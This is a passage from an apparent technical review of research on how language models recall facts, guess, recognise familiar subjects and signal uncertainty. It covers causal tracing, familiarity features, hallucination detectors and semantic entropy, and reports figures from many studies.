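Causal tracing also gave different results for each scenario. Mid-layer MLPs at the end of the subject's name had a clear peak in importance only for exact recall. For guesses and ordinary text, late layers at the last position mattered most. For answers based on cues, tracing found no decisive position, but other measurements suggest that MLPs at the last position produce them. Results from the Llama 2 models supported the same conclusions.

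Blocking attention to the name only slightly lowered the probability of answers based on surface cues. This is odd, since a model that answers "Japan" because a name sounds Japanese should need the name. Saynova and colleagues say this needs more analysis. The information may have already reached the last position through layers that they left unblocked.

They also traced a mixed sample of 1,000 answers, 67% of which were guesses or based on cues. The average still showed the mid-layer peak typical of recall, perhaps because recalled answers tend to have higher probabilities and so dominate the average. A mid-layer peak in the average therefore can't show that most of the answers behind it were recalled, though this doesn't prove that earlier studies examined such mixtures.

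To classify single answers, the researchers trained a small neural network on the tracing results at the first and last tokens of the subject and the last token of the prompt. It correctly identified 72% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 25% for chance. Ordinary text, which isn't a kind of factual answer, was the easiest to recognise and raised these figures. For GPT-2 XL, the classifier identified 91% of ordinary text but 67% of the three kinds of factual answer combined, and 55% of guesses alone. It mislabelled 52 of 250 recalled answers as based on cues.

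The classifier may also score lower on new facts. GPT-2 XL's 1,322 examples of exact recall are rewordings of just 191 facts, so unless the researchers kept all rewordings of a fact in either the training set or the test set, many of the test facts also appeared in training. The classifier also takes a lot of compute to use, because causal tracing needs a separate run of the model for every state it restores.

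### Other explanations for the PRISM patterns

The filters for surface cues miss some cases. GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 confident answers about invented subjects where the filters found no cue. The model couldn't have memorised facts about these subjects, so something else must have suggested the answers. For example, it linked the invented "Nina Schopenhauer" to philosophy, probably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. The dataset contains 8,352 cue-based answers, so these 1,771 suggest that the filters miss roughly one case in six.

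Some examples of exact recall could have the same problem. For instance, GPT-2 XL completes "Shibuya-kei, that was created in" with "Japan". Shibuya-kei is a style of music named after a district of Tokyo, so its name alone suggests the answer. The filter for names doesn't catch this example because it covers only people. Requiring popular subjects makes memorisation more likely, but the model could still be following a cue.

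The subjects also differ in popularity, being well known in the recall group, obscure in the guess group and invented in the cue group. Strong mid-layer activity at the name could therefore show only that the model recognises the subject, not that it knows the fact. Comparing facts that a model knows and doesn't know about equally famous people would help to separate recognising the subject from knowing the fact.

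The labels also depend partly on confidence. An answer counts as recalled only if it stays the same when the prompt is reworded, and as a guess only if it changes, so a pattern that separates the two groups might track confidence more than recall. When Saynova and colleagues traced low-probability answers, late states at the last position had larger effects. They suggest that their test of confidence may need improvement, or that models process high- and low-probability answers differently. PRISM is therefore good evidence that the groups differ internally, but weaker evidence that recall causes the difference.

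### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

Models sometimes guess even though they have stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the club where the band Oasis played its first gig. They count a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it when given the original passage leading up to it, typically about 100 words. They count it as known if the model can usually answer four separate questions about it without the passage. For the Oasis fact, two questions would name the band and ask for the club, and the other two would name the club and ask for the band.

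Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, both released in 2025, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. The definitions widen this gap, because a model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tests, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four knowledge tests. The passage might also help a model work out the answer, although the researchers tried to choose answers that couldn't be guessed from it.

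Two other results are harder to explain this way. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least popular pages and 99.5% from the most popular, but it directly recalled only 63% of the encoded obscure facts, compared with 85% of the encoded popular ones. Reversed questions were also harder mainly when models had to produce the answer. GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse, but across the 13 models, reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form.

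Written reasoning helped reasoning models recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–20% of facts they hadn't encoded. Since each question concerned a single fact, Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mostly helps models find stored answers rather than derive new ones. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which a model didn't produce a correct answer once in 1,000 attempts, even though it ranked that answer above every incorrect candidate.

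Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked for correct answers in the probabilities of the first token. In one example, about half the probability was on ways to begin "Saint Basil's Cathedral", but it was split between "Saint" (0.24), "C" (0.13), "St" (0.12) and rarer forms. The model instead produced "Mos", the start of "Moscow", which had a probability of 0.31. In nine chat models, 16% to 47% of wrong answers came with a probability of at least 0.2 on the first tokens of the correct answer, and this share rose with model size.

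These figures probably overstate how often the model had stored the right answer. In about 80% of the cases, the model began with a correct first token and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability on "Adam" may have reflected "Adam Levine" rather than "Adam Smith". Cases in which the model chose a wrong first token are better evidence, but they make up only 3% to 10% of all wrong answers.

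### Answers that researchers can decode but the model doesn't give

The correct answer might also be readable from earlier layers of the network. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 factual questions each. When a model didn't rank the first token of the correct answer highest, they tried to decode that token from the middle layers. They counted it as readable if it scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same kind, such as other birthplaces.

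Depending on the model and the decoding method, the correct token was readable in 23% to 43% of failures. A probe trained on random labels found it in 10% to 15%, so some of the apparent successes were due to chance. The three decoding methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures. Whether an answer is readable therefore depends partly on the decoding method, and this test can't give a precise count of stored facts.

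Ruscio and Thompson then adjusted the final state to give the correct token as much support as correct answers typically have. This put it first in 83% to 92% of failures, compared with less than 1% for a random change of the same size. The result is weak evidence of what the model had stored, because they supplied the answer and pushed directly towards it. Among failures with similar logit margins, readable ones were repaired less often than unreadable ones in all eight models.

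The better evidence comes from questions that a model answered correctly in one format but not in another. Replacing the state entering the late layers of the failed run with the corresponding state from the successful run recovered the correct first token in 56% to 89% of cases. Using a state from a different question did so in 0% to 12%. The successful run shows that the model could produce the answer, and the copying shows that question-specific information was enough to restore it. But these tests used only 18 to 45 pairs per model.

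### Supplying the first token

People who have a word on the tip of their tongue can often produce it once they hear its first sound. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), a separate study with the same main title, gave language models a similar cue by writing the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's response and letting it continue. The study focused on answers of at least two tokens, since the cue would otherwise be the whole answer.

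In 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions, and 40% to 50% in every model except the three least accurate. Random tokens lowered accuracy in all models. In checks on Llama 3.1, plausible but wrong first tokens also lowered accuracy, and a general phrase for introducing an answer made no difference.

A correct first token doesn't guarantee a correct answer. When Ruscio and Thompson applied their edit during generation, it produced a correct full answer in only 31% to 38% of failures.

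The cue also gives away part of the answer. A model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" could guess "Paris" without having stored the fact. Sok and colleagues tested this by pairing questions with the same type of answer and swapping their cues, so that a question whose answer is "Paris" might get the start of "London". They chose pairs where the model had assigned similar probabilities to the two starts, and used questions where the correct start wasn't among its likely candidates.

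Correct and incorrect cues changed the model's answer about equally often, so a changed answer is not a sign of stored knowledge. But the four models they tested continued the correct start more confidently in 60% to 67% of questions, when chance would be 50%. Suppose a model recognises the correct start in a share *r* of questions and otherwise favours either start at random:

share favouring the correct start = r + (1 − r) / 2

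Under this simple assumption, the models recognised the correct start in 20% to 33% of these questions. The true figure could differ, but the result suggests that guessing from the cue explains many of the corrections and stored knowledge explains some of the rest.

When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned in writing without the cue, it reached the correct answer at least once in 16 attempts for 77% of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59% of its errors overall. For the 70B version, the figures were 62% and 47%. Repeated attempts give lucky guesses more chances, but the higher rate among errors that the cue corrected fits with the models having stored more of those answers.

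The method can't correct answers in normal use because it needs to know how the right answer begins. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers tried 36 first characters and used the model's scores to choose among the resulting answers. This helped about as much as beam search, a standard way of comparing several possible continuations. Trying all 36 produced a correct answer for two-thirds of the questions, but the model usually continued its own wrong start more confidently.

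## Recognising a subject without knowing the answer

A model can recognise the subject of a question without knowing the answer. Familiarity depends only on the subject, while recall also depends on which fact is requested. A model should therefore be about as familiar with Barack Obama whether a user asks where he was born or who his first teacher was, but it might recall only his birthplace. A familiarity signal is internal activity showing that the model recognises the subject, whether or not it knows the answer.

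The two are easy to confuse in experiments, as with the PRISM data, because models usually know more about famous subjects.

### Features for known and unknown subjects

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for familiarity signals in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models about some 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs, for instance who directed a film or how many people live in a city. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They then used sparse autoencoders to find features at the last token of each name that separate the two groups:

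separation score = share of known subjects that activate the feature − share of unknown subjects that activate it

To find features that mark unknown subjects, the researchers reversed the subtraction. They wanted general features, so they chose those that scored well even on the type of subject where each scored lowest. The best "known" feature responded to LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. The best "unknown" feature responded to an invented player called Wilson Brown, to "20 Angry Men" and to the misspelled "Michael Joordan". Llama 3.1 8B had similar features.

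These features can't show that a model can recall a particular fact. A city counts as known if the model gets its country and one other fact right, even if it gets the population wrong. Also, in "The film 12 Angry Men was directed by", the model processes the title before "was directed by", so a feature at the end of the title can't depend on which fact the model has to supply.

To test whether the features affect refusals, Ferrando and colleagues strengthened them in the chat versions of the models. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question about unknown subjects. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

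The changes were large, about twice the size of the model's normal internal state, and stronger changes didn't always produce more refusals. Without any change, Gemma 2 2B gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unfamiliar to the model. It refused to answer at strengths from 200 to 400, but at 500 it described him as a professional soccer player.

The same features also affect recall. The attention heads that extract facts about a subject attend more to known subjects than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even for known subjects. A model that fails to recognise a name may therefore be less able to retrieve what it has stored about the subject.

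### Refusal by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced how familiarity affects refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without the usual chat format, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it had no definite record of a sports figure with that name. For Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

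In the attribution graph for Batkin, features that respond to any chat prompt activated a group of "can't answer" features, so refusal seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears, strengthened the refusal. In the Jordan graph, features specific to him activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppressed the refusal. On this account, Haiku declines to answer about Batkin because nothing about his name suppresses the refusal, so it doesn't have to detect that it is ignorant of him.

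Strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

Strengthening the "unknown name" features, however, was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, possibly because the "known answer" features were still suppressing the refusal. The successful interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

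### The paper that Andrej Karpathy didn't write

The circuit can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, Haiku answered that it couldn't confidently name one.

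Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed these "known" features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson, and activating them made Haiku invent a paper.

This is good evidence that familiarity with Karpathy helped cause the false answer. It also suggests that "known answer" is a misleading label, since these features were active when Haiku couldn't give the correct answer.

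It is less clear how Haiku chose the paper. Lindsey and colleagues describe the choice as a reasonable guess, because Karpathy works on deep learning and the paper is well known in that field. Haiku may have improvised, naming a paper it would name for any deep learning researcher, or it may have recalled a false association between Karpathy and this paper that it learned in training. Asking the same question about other researchers in the field would help show which happened.

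### Recognition and accuracy in larger models

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured familiarity and accuracy on the same subjects. The study asked four versions of Bielik, a Polish language model, to describe 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Before the model answered, it measured how concentrated the activity in each MLP layer was:

share of neuron i = (its activation)² / sum of all squared activations

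concentration = sum of (share of each neuron)²

The concentration is 1 if one neuron accounts for all the activity and 0.01 if 100 neurons are equally active. The study also used a related measure, entropy, and reported whichever of the two worked better. The table compares this familiarity signal with the number of famous athletes each model described correctly in all five attempts.

| Model size | AUROC, famous vs invented athletes | Correct, lenient marking | Correct, strict marking |
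|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.95 | 6 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 16 of 42 | 2 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 24 of 42 | 10 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 33 of 42 | 19 of 42 |

Even the smallest model's activity separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but its answers were mostly wrong. Small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added false achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The strict marking overstates how often the models were wrong, because it could fail an answer for being cut off.

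The signal separated famous athletes from obscure real ones at least about as well as from invented ones (0.97 to 1.00), so odd-looking invented names don't explain it. But telling famous people from invented ones is an easy test, so the familiarity signal might also improve with model size in ways these scores can't show.

The signal was much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones about famous athletes. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the largest model, but that model answered wrongly about only nine athletes in the test. In other cases, probes did no better than with shuffled labels.

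The models also rarely acted on the signal. Across 2,520 answers about athletes of all three kinds, they declined twice and hedged once.

A follow-up by the same author, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), tested whether familiarity could control refusals in Gemma-4-12B, a newer open model. The direction used was:

direction = average state for famous athletes − average state for obscure and invented athletes

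Pushing the model towards "unfamiliar" raised its refusal rate for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing it towards "familiar" lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model fluently made up their biographies. Random changes of the same size never caused a refusal, but they are a weak comparison because the largest ones turned the output into nonsense. The study also used the same athletes to find the direction and to test it, which may have made the effect look larger.

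The largest Bielik model and two models from other families never declined to answer in 1,600 responses each, although probes could distinguish real subjects from invented ones in all three. Gemma refused 52% to 64% of questions about real people but only 3% of questions about cities. A model's refusals therefore depend on both what it recognises and how it has learned to respond, and a confident answer is weak evidence that the subject is familiar.

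### Errors with and without a stored association

Familiarity can also lead a model to recall something false, as when it gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace. Cheang and colleagues tested whether detectors can catch such errors, using 12,293 prompts that asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth.

They called an error associated if blocking attention to the person's name changed the output more than it did on average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Mistral's figures were similar.

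They then trained or tested separate detectors on each kind of error. The table shows how well each detector distinguished Llama's errors from its correct answers.

| Information used | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Internal state at the last position | 0.93 | 0.69 |
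| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The last two detectors did no better than chance on associated errors. Comparing five sampled answers for consistency also worked poorly on these errors, with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.84 for unassociated ones. A model that has linked a person to the wrong answer can repeat it consistently.

Cheang and colleagues also tried training Llama to decline questions it would get wrong. They trained it on 1,000 errors of one kind, paired with refusals, and 1,000 correct answers it was meant to keep giving, then tested it on new questions.

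| Errors used in training | Unassociated errors declined | Associated errors declined |
|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% |
| Associated | 23.5% | 33% |

Training on unassociated errors also made Llama decline 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. It was therefore no more likely to decline questions on which it had made associated errors than questions it had answered correctly.

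Cheang and colleagues argue that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true. When the model recalls something, information from the subject's name changes the state at the last position in a way specific to that person. Without such recall, the prompt's wording has more influence, and the states stay more alike. At layer 25 of Llama, the average cosine similarity was about 0.5 within unassociated errors, and about 0.2 within both correct answers and associated errors. The last two groups overlapped almost completely.

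The overlap was only partial for at least one detector. An AUROC of 0.69 is better than chance, so the states contained some information that helped separate true answers from false associations. That information might reflect truth, or something easier to detect, such as whether the prompt asked for a birth date or a spouse.

### Whether the labels guarantee the result

Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors in a way that guaranteed the associated ones would depend on attention to the subject, as correct answers do. The similarity they were looking for may therefore be a result of the sorting.

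Cheang and colleagues accept that this explains the attention results, but point to two other interventions, which disrupted the internal states at the subject's name and at the last position. Both strongly affected correct answers and associated errors, but had less effect on unassociated errors. They treat this as independent evidence that correct answers and associated errors share a mechanism.

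The test at the subject's name is only partly independent, because the state there can reach the last position only through attention, which the researchers blocked to create the labels. The test at the last position is better. But both tests measure how much the output changes, which could partly reflect the model's confidence. A disruption can change the output more when the model puts nearly all its probability on one name than when it spreads the probability over many. Correct answers and associated errors had more concentrated probabilities than unassociated errors did.

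The internal states at the subject's name provide some evidence that doesn't depend on disrupting the model. In Llama's middle layers, these states were about as large for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5% smaller for unassociated errors. The labels don't guarantee this difference, but the subjects' fame could still explain it. Unassociated errors were far more common for obscure subjects, making up 94% of answers about the least popular ones, and popularity alone predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.87.

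The results are therefore strong evidence that the detectors miss many false answers about familiar people, but weaker evidence that the detectors measure recall rather than just familiarity.

Some associated errors may also be guesses based on surface cues in the name, and blocking attention to the name removes those cues too. For example, a model asked for the father of Brenda Johnston could invent a man with the surname Johnston. Cheang and colleagues excluded questions about facts that models can often guess from a name, such as citizenship, but a father's surname is often just as easy to guess.

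### What a perfect recall detector would miss

Suppose a detector could perfectly identify recalled answers, and suppose that Cheang and colleagues' labels are right and every correct answer was recalled. For Llama, it would reject all 7,381 unassociated errors and accept the 3,506 correct answers and 1,406 associated errors:

share of accepted answers that are wrong = 1,406 / (3,506 + 1,406) = 29%

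This would be a large improvement on the original error rate of 71%, but more than a quarter of the accepted answers would still be false. Those false answers would tend to look confident and concern well-known people. Improving the detector wouldn't help, because it would already perform its task perfectly.

Looking for unusually weak associations may not help either. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, studied questions where a model must choose between two people. In one example, the correct musician recorded for Warner Bros. Records but had no connection with the group the All-Stars. The second clue rules out Eric Clapton and leaves Rod Stewart, but the model chose Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that the model linked the record label more strongly to Clapton than to Stewart.

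On similar questions about scientists, removing the information in one key phrase changed the model's preference by an average of 0.45 for wrong answers and 0.50 for right ones, so a strong association was no sign of an error. Conflict between phrases was slightly more informative. Two phrases pushed the model towards different people in 19% of pairs for wrong answers and 14% for right ones.

Models make many of these mistakes even when they can recall the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two scientists and also asked about each scientist separately. In one Claude configuration, the model answered both separate questions correctly in 61% of the cases where it chose wrongly. Models got both facts wrong in at most 5.5% of errors.

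Tong and colleagues use this to build a different kind of detector, which finds the phrase that most affects the model's choice, removes it and asks the question again. If a misleading association caused the answer, removing the phrase often lets the model switch to the right person. If the phrase was good evidence for a correct answer, removing it tends to leave the model undecided. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.91 on questions about scientists where the model knew the underlying facts. Because it compares two candidate answers, it is harder to apply to open questions.

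The answer itself may provide further evidence. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect false answers in 12 models, then blocked the flow of information from key words in the question. Some of the probes' predictions changed, while others barely moved even when the researchers removed the question. The predictions that didn't depend on the question were more common for obscure subjects. Using evidence from both the question and the answer improved detection by up to 10%.

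This suggests that not all internal signals of truth come from recalling facts about the subject. But Luo and colleagues found the second kind mainly where models lacked knowledge, while associated errors mostly concern familiar subjects. A short answer such as "Chicago" can't be judged on its own, because whether it is right depends on the question.

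## Uncertainty and why it is not the same as guessing

Cheang and colleagues found that comparing several sampled answers catches many of a model's errors about obscure people but misses most of its errors about familiar ones. The comparison measures uncertainty, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over different answers. Guessing is a way of arriving at an answer. A model with no stored facts about Brenda Johnston may split its probability between several cities or put nearly all of it on Portland, but it is guessing in both cases.

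### Uncertainty about words and about meanings

Token entropy measures a model's uncertainty about the next token:

token entropy = − sum over all tokens of p(token) · ln p(token)

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is 0 if one token has all the probability and 0.69 if two tokens have half each. These values are in nats, the unit for entropy calculated with the natural logarithm. Averaging the entropy over the tokens of an answer gives a score for the whole answer.

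High token entropy may reflect only a choice of wording. Asked for the capital of France, a model could begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The" and give the same answer each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measure entropy over meanings. They sample about ten answers, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and calculate:

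semantic entropy = − sum over meanings of p(meaning) · ln p(meaning)

In the simplest version, the probability of a meaning is its share of the samples. If six of ten samples have one meaning, three have another and one has a third, the semantic entropy is:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90 nats

Ten different meanings would give 2.30. Ten samples with the same wrong answer give 0, exactly like ten samples with the same right answer.

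Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to catch what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked repeatedly for the target of the drug sotorasib may sometimes name the right one and sometimes a closely related wrong one. Confabulation is narrower than improvisation, because an improvised answer can be right by luck or be the same every time.

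Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wording. The result depends on how well the method groups answers by meaning. When asked for the date the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in another. The method counted these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer as likely wrong.

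### Estimating uncertainty from a single answer

Sampling ten answers to check one takes a lot of compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a statistical refinement that reaches the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average, but it still requires several.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sample answers only during training. They calculated the semantic entropy for many questions, labelled each one high or low, and trained a linear probe to predict the label from a single internal state. Nobody has to mark the answers as right or wrong. The probes predicted the labels with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, and did only slightly worse when they used the state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

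Some of this success came from one dataset's many yes-or-no questions. Their answers have few possible meanings, so a probe could do well just by recognising this type of question. To check for such shortcuts, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B trivia questions along with passages containing the answers. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's entropy estimates fell too, although it had been trained without passages. This is good evidence that the probe tracks uncertainty in general, though an average shift doesn't show that it was right about individual questions.

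The probes also predicted wrong answers. On tasks they hadn't seen, they beat probes trained on correctness by 0.02 to 0.11 in AUROC, but they did worse than sampling. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world.

Estimating uncertainty with little compute may not require a model's internal states. The method in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) uses the whole distribution of token entropies within one answer, including its extremes, instead of just the average. Across ten models and eight sets of questions, its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that sample several answers.

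### Missing knowledge and many good answers

If a model asked to name a river in France is equally likely to give any of ten correct answers, the entropy of its answer is 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten options. This uncertainty doesn't come from missing knowledge. Researchers call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge and aleatoric when no amount of knowledge would remove it.

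*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses the Swedish lake Vänern as an example. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so uncertainty about it is epistemic, meaning that the model lacks knowledge. "Vänern is" has many correct continuations, so a model can be uncertain about the next word even if it knows the facts about the lake.

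To label such cases automatically, they compared a small model, LLaMA 7B, with a larger LLaMA model on text that neither had seen in training. They chose tokens where the small model was about equally uncertain, with an entropy between 2 and 3 bits (the same measure with base-2 logarithms). They counted this uncertainty as epistemic if the larger model was almost certain of the next token, and as aleatoric if the larger model was about as uncertain as the small one.

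A linear probe on the small model's internal state separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94. The small model's entropy scored only 0.54, as expected, because the researchers had chosen tokens with similar entropy. The internal state therefore contains information about the kind of uncertainty, which entropy does not capture. However, the test excluded borderline cases, and including them lowered accuracy from about 85% to 75%.

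A second method needs no training. The researchers showed the model a prompt with a candidate continuation filled in, then repeated the prompt alone. They expected the model to copy the continuation more readily if it lacked knowledge. This worked moderately well on LLaMA models, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.71, but barely beat chance on the Pythia family.

The labels depend on which questions the larger model can answer. If it can't answer where Brenda Johnston was born either, her birthplace counts as unknowable, even though she was born somewhere. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the general point with a coin toss, which is random to an ordinary observer but predictable to someone who knows the coin's exact physical state. The distinction between unknowable and merely unknown is clear only relative to a chosen model of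 the situation. The probe detects that a better-informed model would be certain, which doesn't show whether the small model guessed.

### Confident answers without knowledge

GPT-2 XL's answers about invented people stayed the same when the questions were reworded, which is the clearest evidence that models can improvise consistently. A measure based on agreement between answers would tend not to flag them as improvised.

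Models also make confident errors on questions they can answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They asked these questions again after a short introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the answers that became wrong. In 10% to 40% of these errors, depending on the model and the measure of certainty, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

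Training a model to follow instructions made its certainty less informative. About a fifth of the errors by the base version of Mistral 7B had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about a fifth of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

Different introductions often led to the same confident errors, so random noise doesn't explain them. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, confident errors under two introductions overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. But the errors aren't necessarily improvised, since the model had the right answer stored and a false association may have overridden it.

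Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, treat knowledge and certainty as separate properties of an error, which gives four kinds:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the right answer stored | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| The model doesn't have it stored | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

To test the division of errors by whether the model knows the answer, the researchers shifted its internal activity away from the pattern typical of wrong answers and towards that of right ones. This shift can help only if the model has a correct answer to retrieve. It corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions the model had answered correctly before, but only 5% to 7% on questions it had always got wrong. The gap supports the division, though most errors of both kinds remained.

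In this scheme, "uninformed guess" covers both false facts the model memorised and answers it made up. If the model confidently said that Obama was born in Chicago or that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, either answer would count as an uninformed guess. So even perfect measurements of knowledge and certainty would not identify which answers were improvised.

Newer models show the same weakness. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on seven datasets, and standard semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62. Semantic entropy is 0 by definition when all samples fall into one group. Across the models in the study, this happened for 39% to 99% of wrongly answered questions, with the lowest share on ambiguous questions and the highest on financial summaries.

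Some of these samples probably did differ. The researchers grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers, and two financial summaries with different figures can have almost identical embeddings. A measure that used the same similarities without sorting answers into groups scored 0.75 on the summaries, compared with 0.49 for standard semantic entropy. On questions about finance and law, it scored only 0.54, compared with 0.51, which fits better with GPT-5.4 repeating the same wrong answers.

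Token probabilities caught some errors that semantic entropy missed. On six of the seven datasets, when all samples fell into one group, wrong answers typically had higher token uncertainty than right ones. But 21% to 56% of these wrong answers, depending on the dataset, still had lower token uncertainty than the typical right answer.

### Uncertain answers that are not guesses

A model can also be uncertain about an answer it has mostly computed. In long sums, Qwen3-4B seemed to choose almost at random between two neighbouring digits when a carry was close to a threshold. If ten samples of such a sum split evenly between two totals that differ in one digit, the semantic entropy is 0.69 nats. If ten samples all place Brenda Johnston in Portland, which is a guess, the entropy is 0. Ranking these answers by uncertainty would make the calculation look more likely to be fabricated than the guess.

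Uncertainty about wording is easier to remove. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, Llama 2 70B was asked which sector of construction includes refineries and power plants, and it gave the same answer in several different sentences. Entropy over wording wrongly marked this as a confabulation, but semantic entropy did not.

Recalled answers can be uncertain too. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, models gave many correct answers with low certainty, although they had already answered the same questions correctly six times in a row. A stricter certainty threshold would catch more of the confident errors, but it would also reject more of these correct answers.

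### Whether models represent their own uncertainty

Researchers can calculate entropy from any model's output, just as they can calculate the average length of its sentences. That doesn't show that the model represents its uncertainty or uses it for anything.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that adjust confidence in several models with up to 7 billion parameters. These entropy neurons are in the last layer and add large values to the residual stream in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. But the model rescales the final state according to its overall size before calculating the logits, so enlarging the state in this way shrinks all the logits. If "Austin" were 7.4 times as likely as "Houston", halving every logit would make it only 2.7 times as likely, but "Austin" would still rank first.

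When a passage repeats in GPT-2 Small's input, the model can predict the next token with high confidence by copying. One entropy neuron becomes more active during the repeat and lowers this confidence. Holding the neuron at its earlier average level cut the entropy, or spread, of the model's predictions by up to 70%. In ordinary text, the neuron made correct predictions slightly worse but made confident mistakes less severe.

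A model's confidence can therefore change without any change in its answer or in how it found that answer. This is strong evidence of a mechanism that regulates confidence, but not of a signal for guessing. Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that move the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens, which models tend to rely on when uncertain. Improvised answers draw on these frequencies too, but the experiments used ordinary text and didn't test whether the neurons help produce made-up facts.

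Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use confidence to decide when to answer. They gave four models multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than the other predictors they tested, such as the question's topic.

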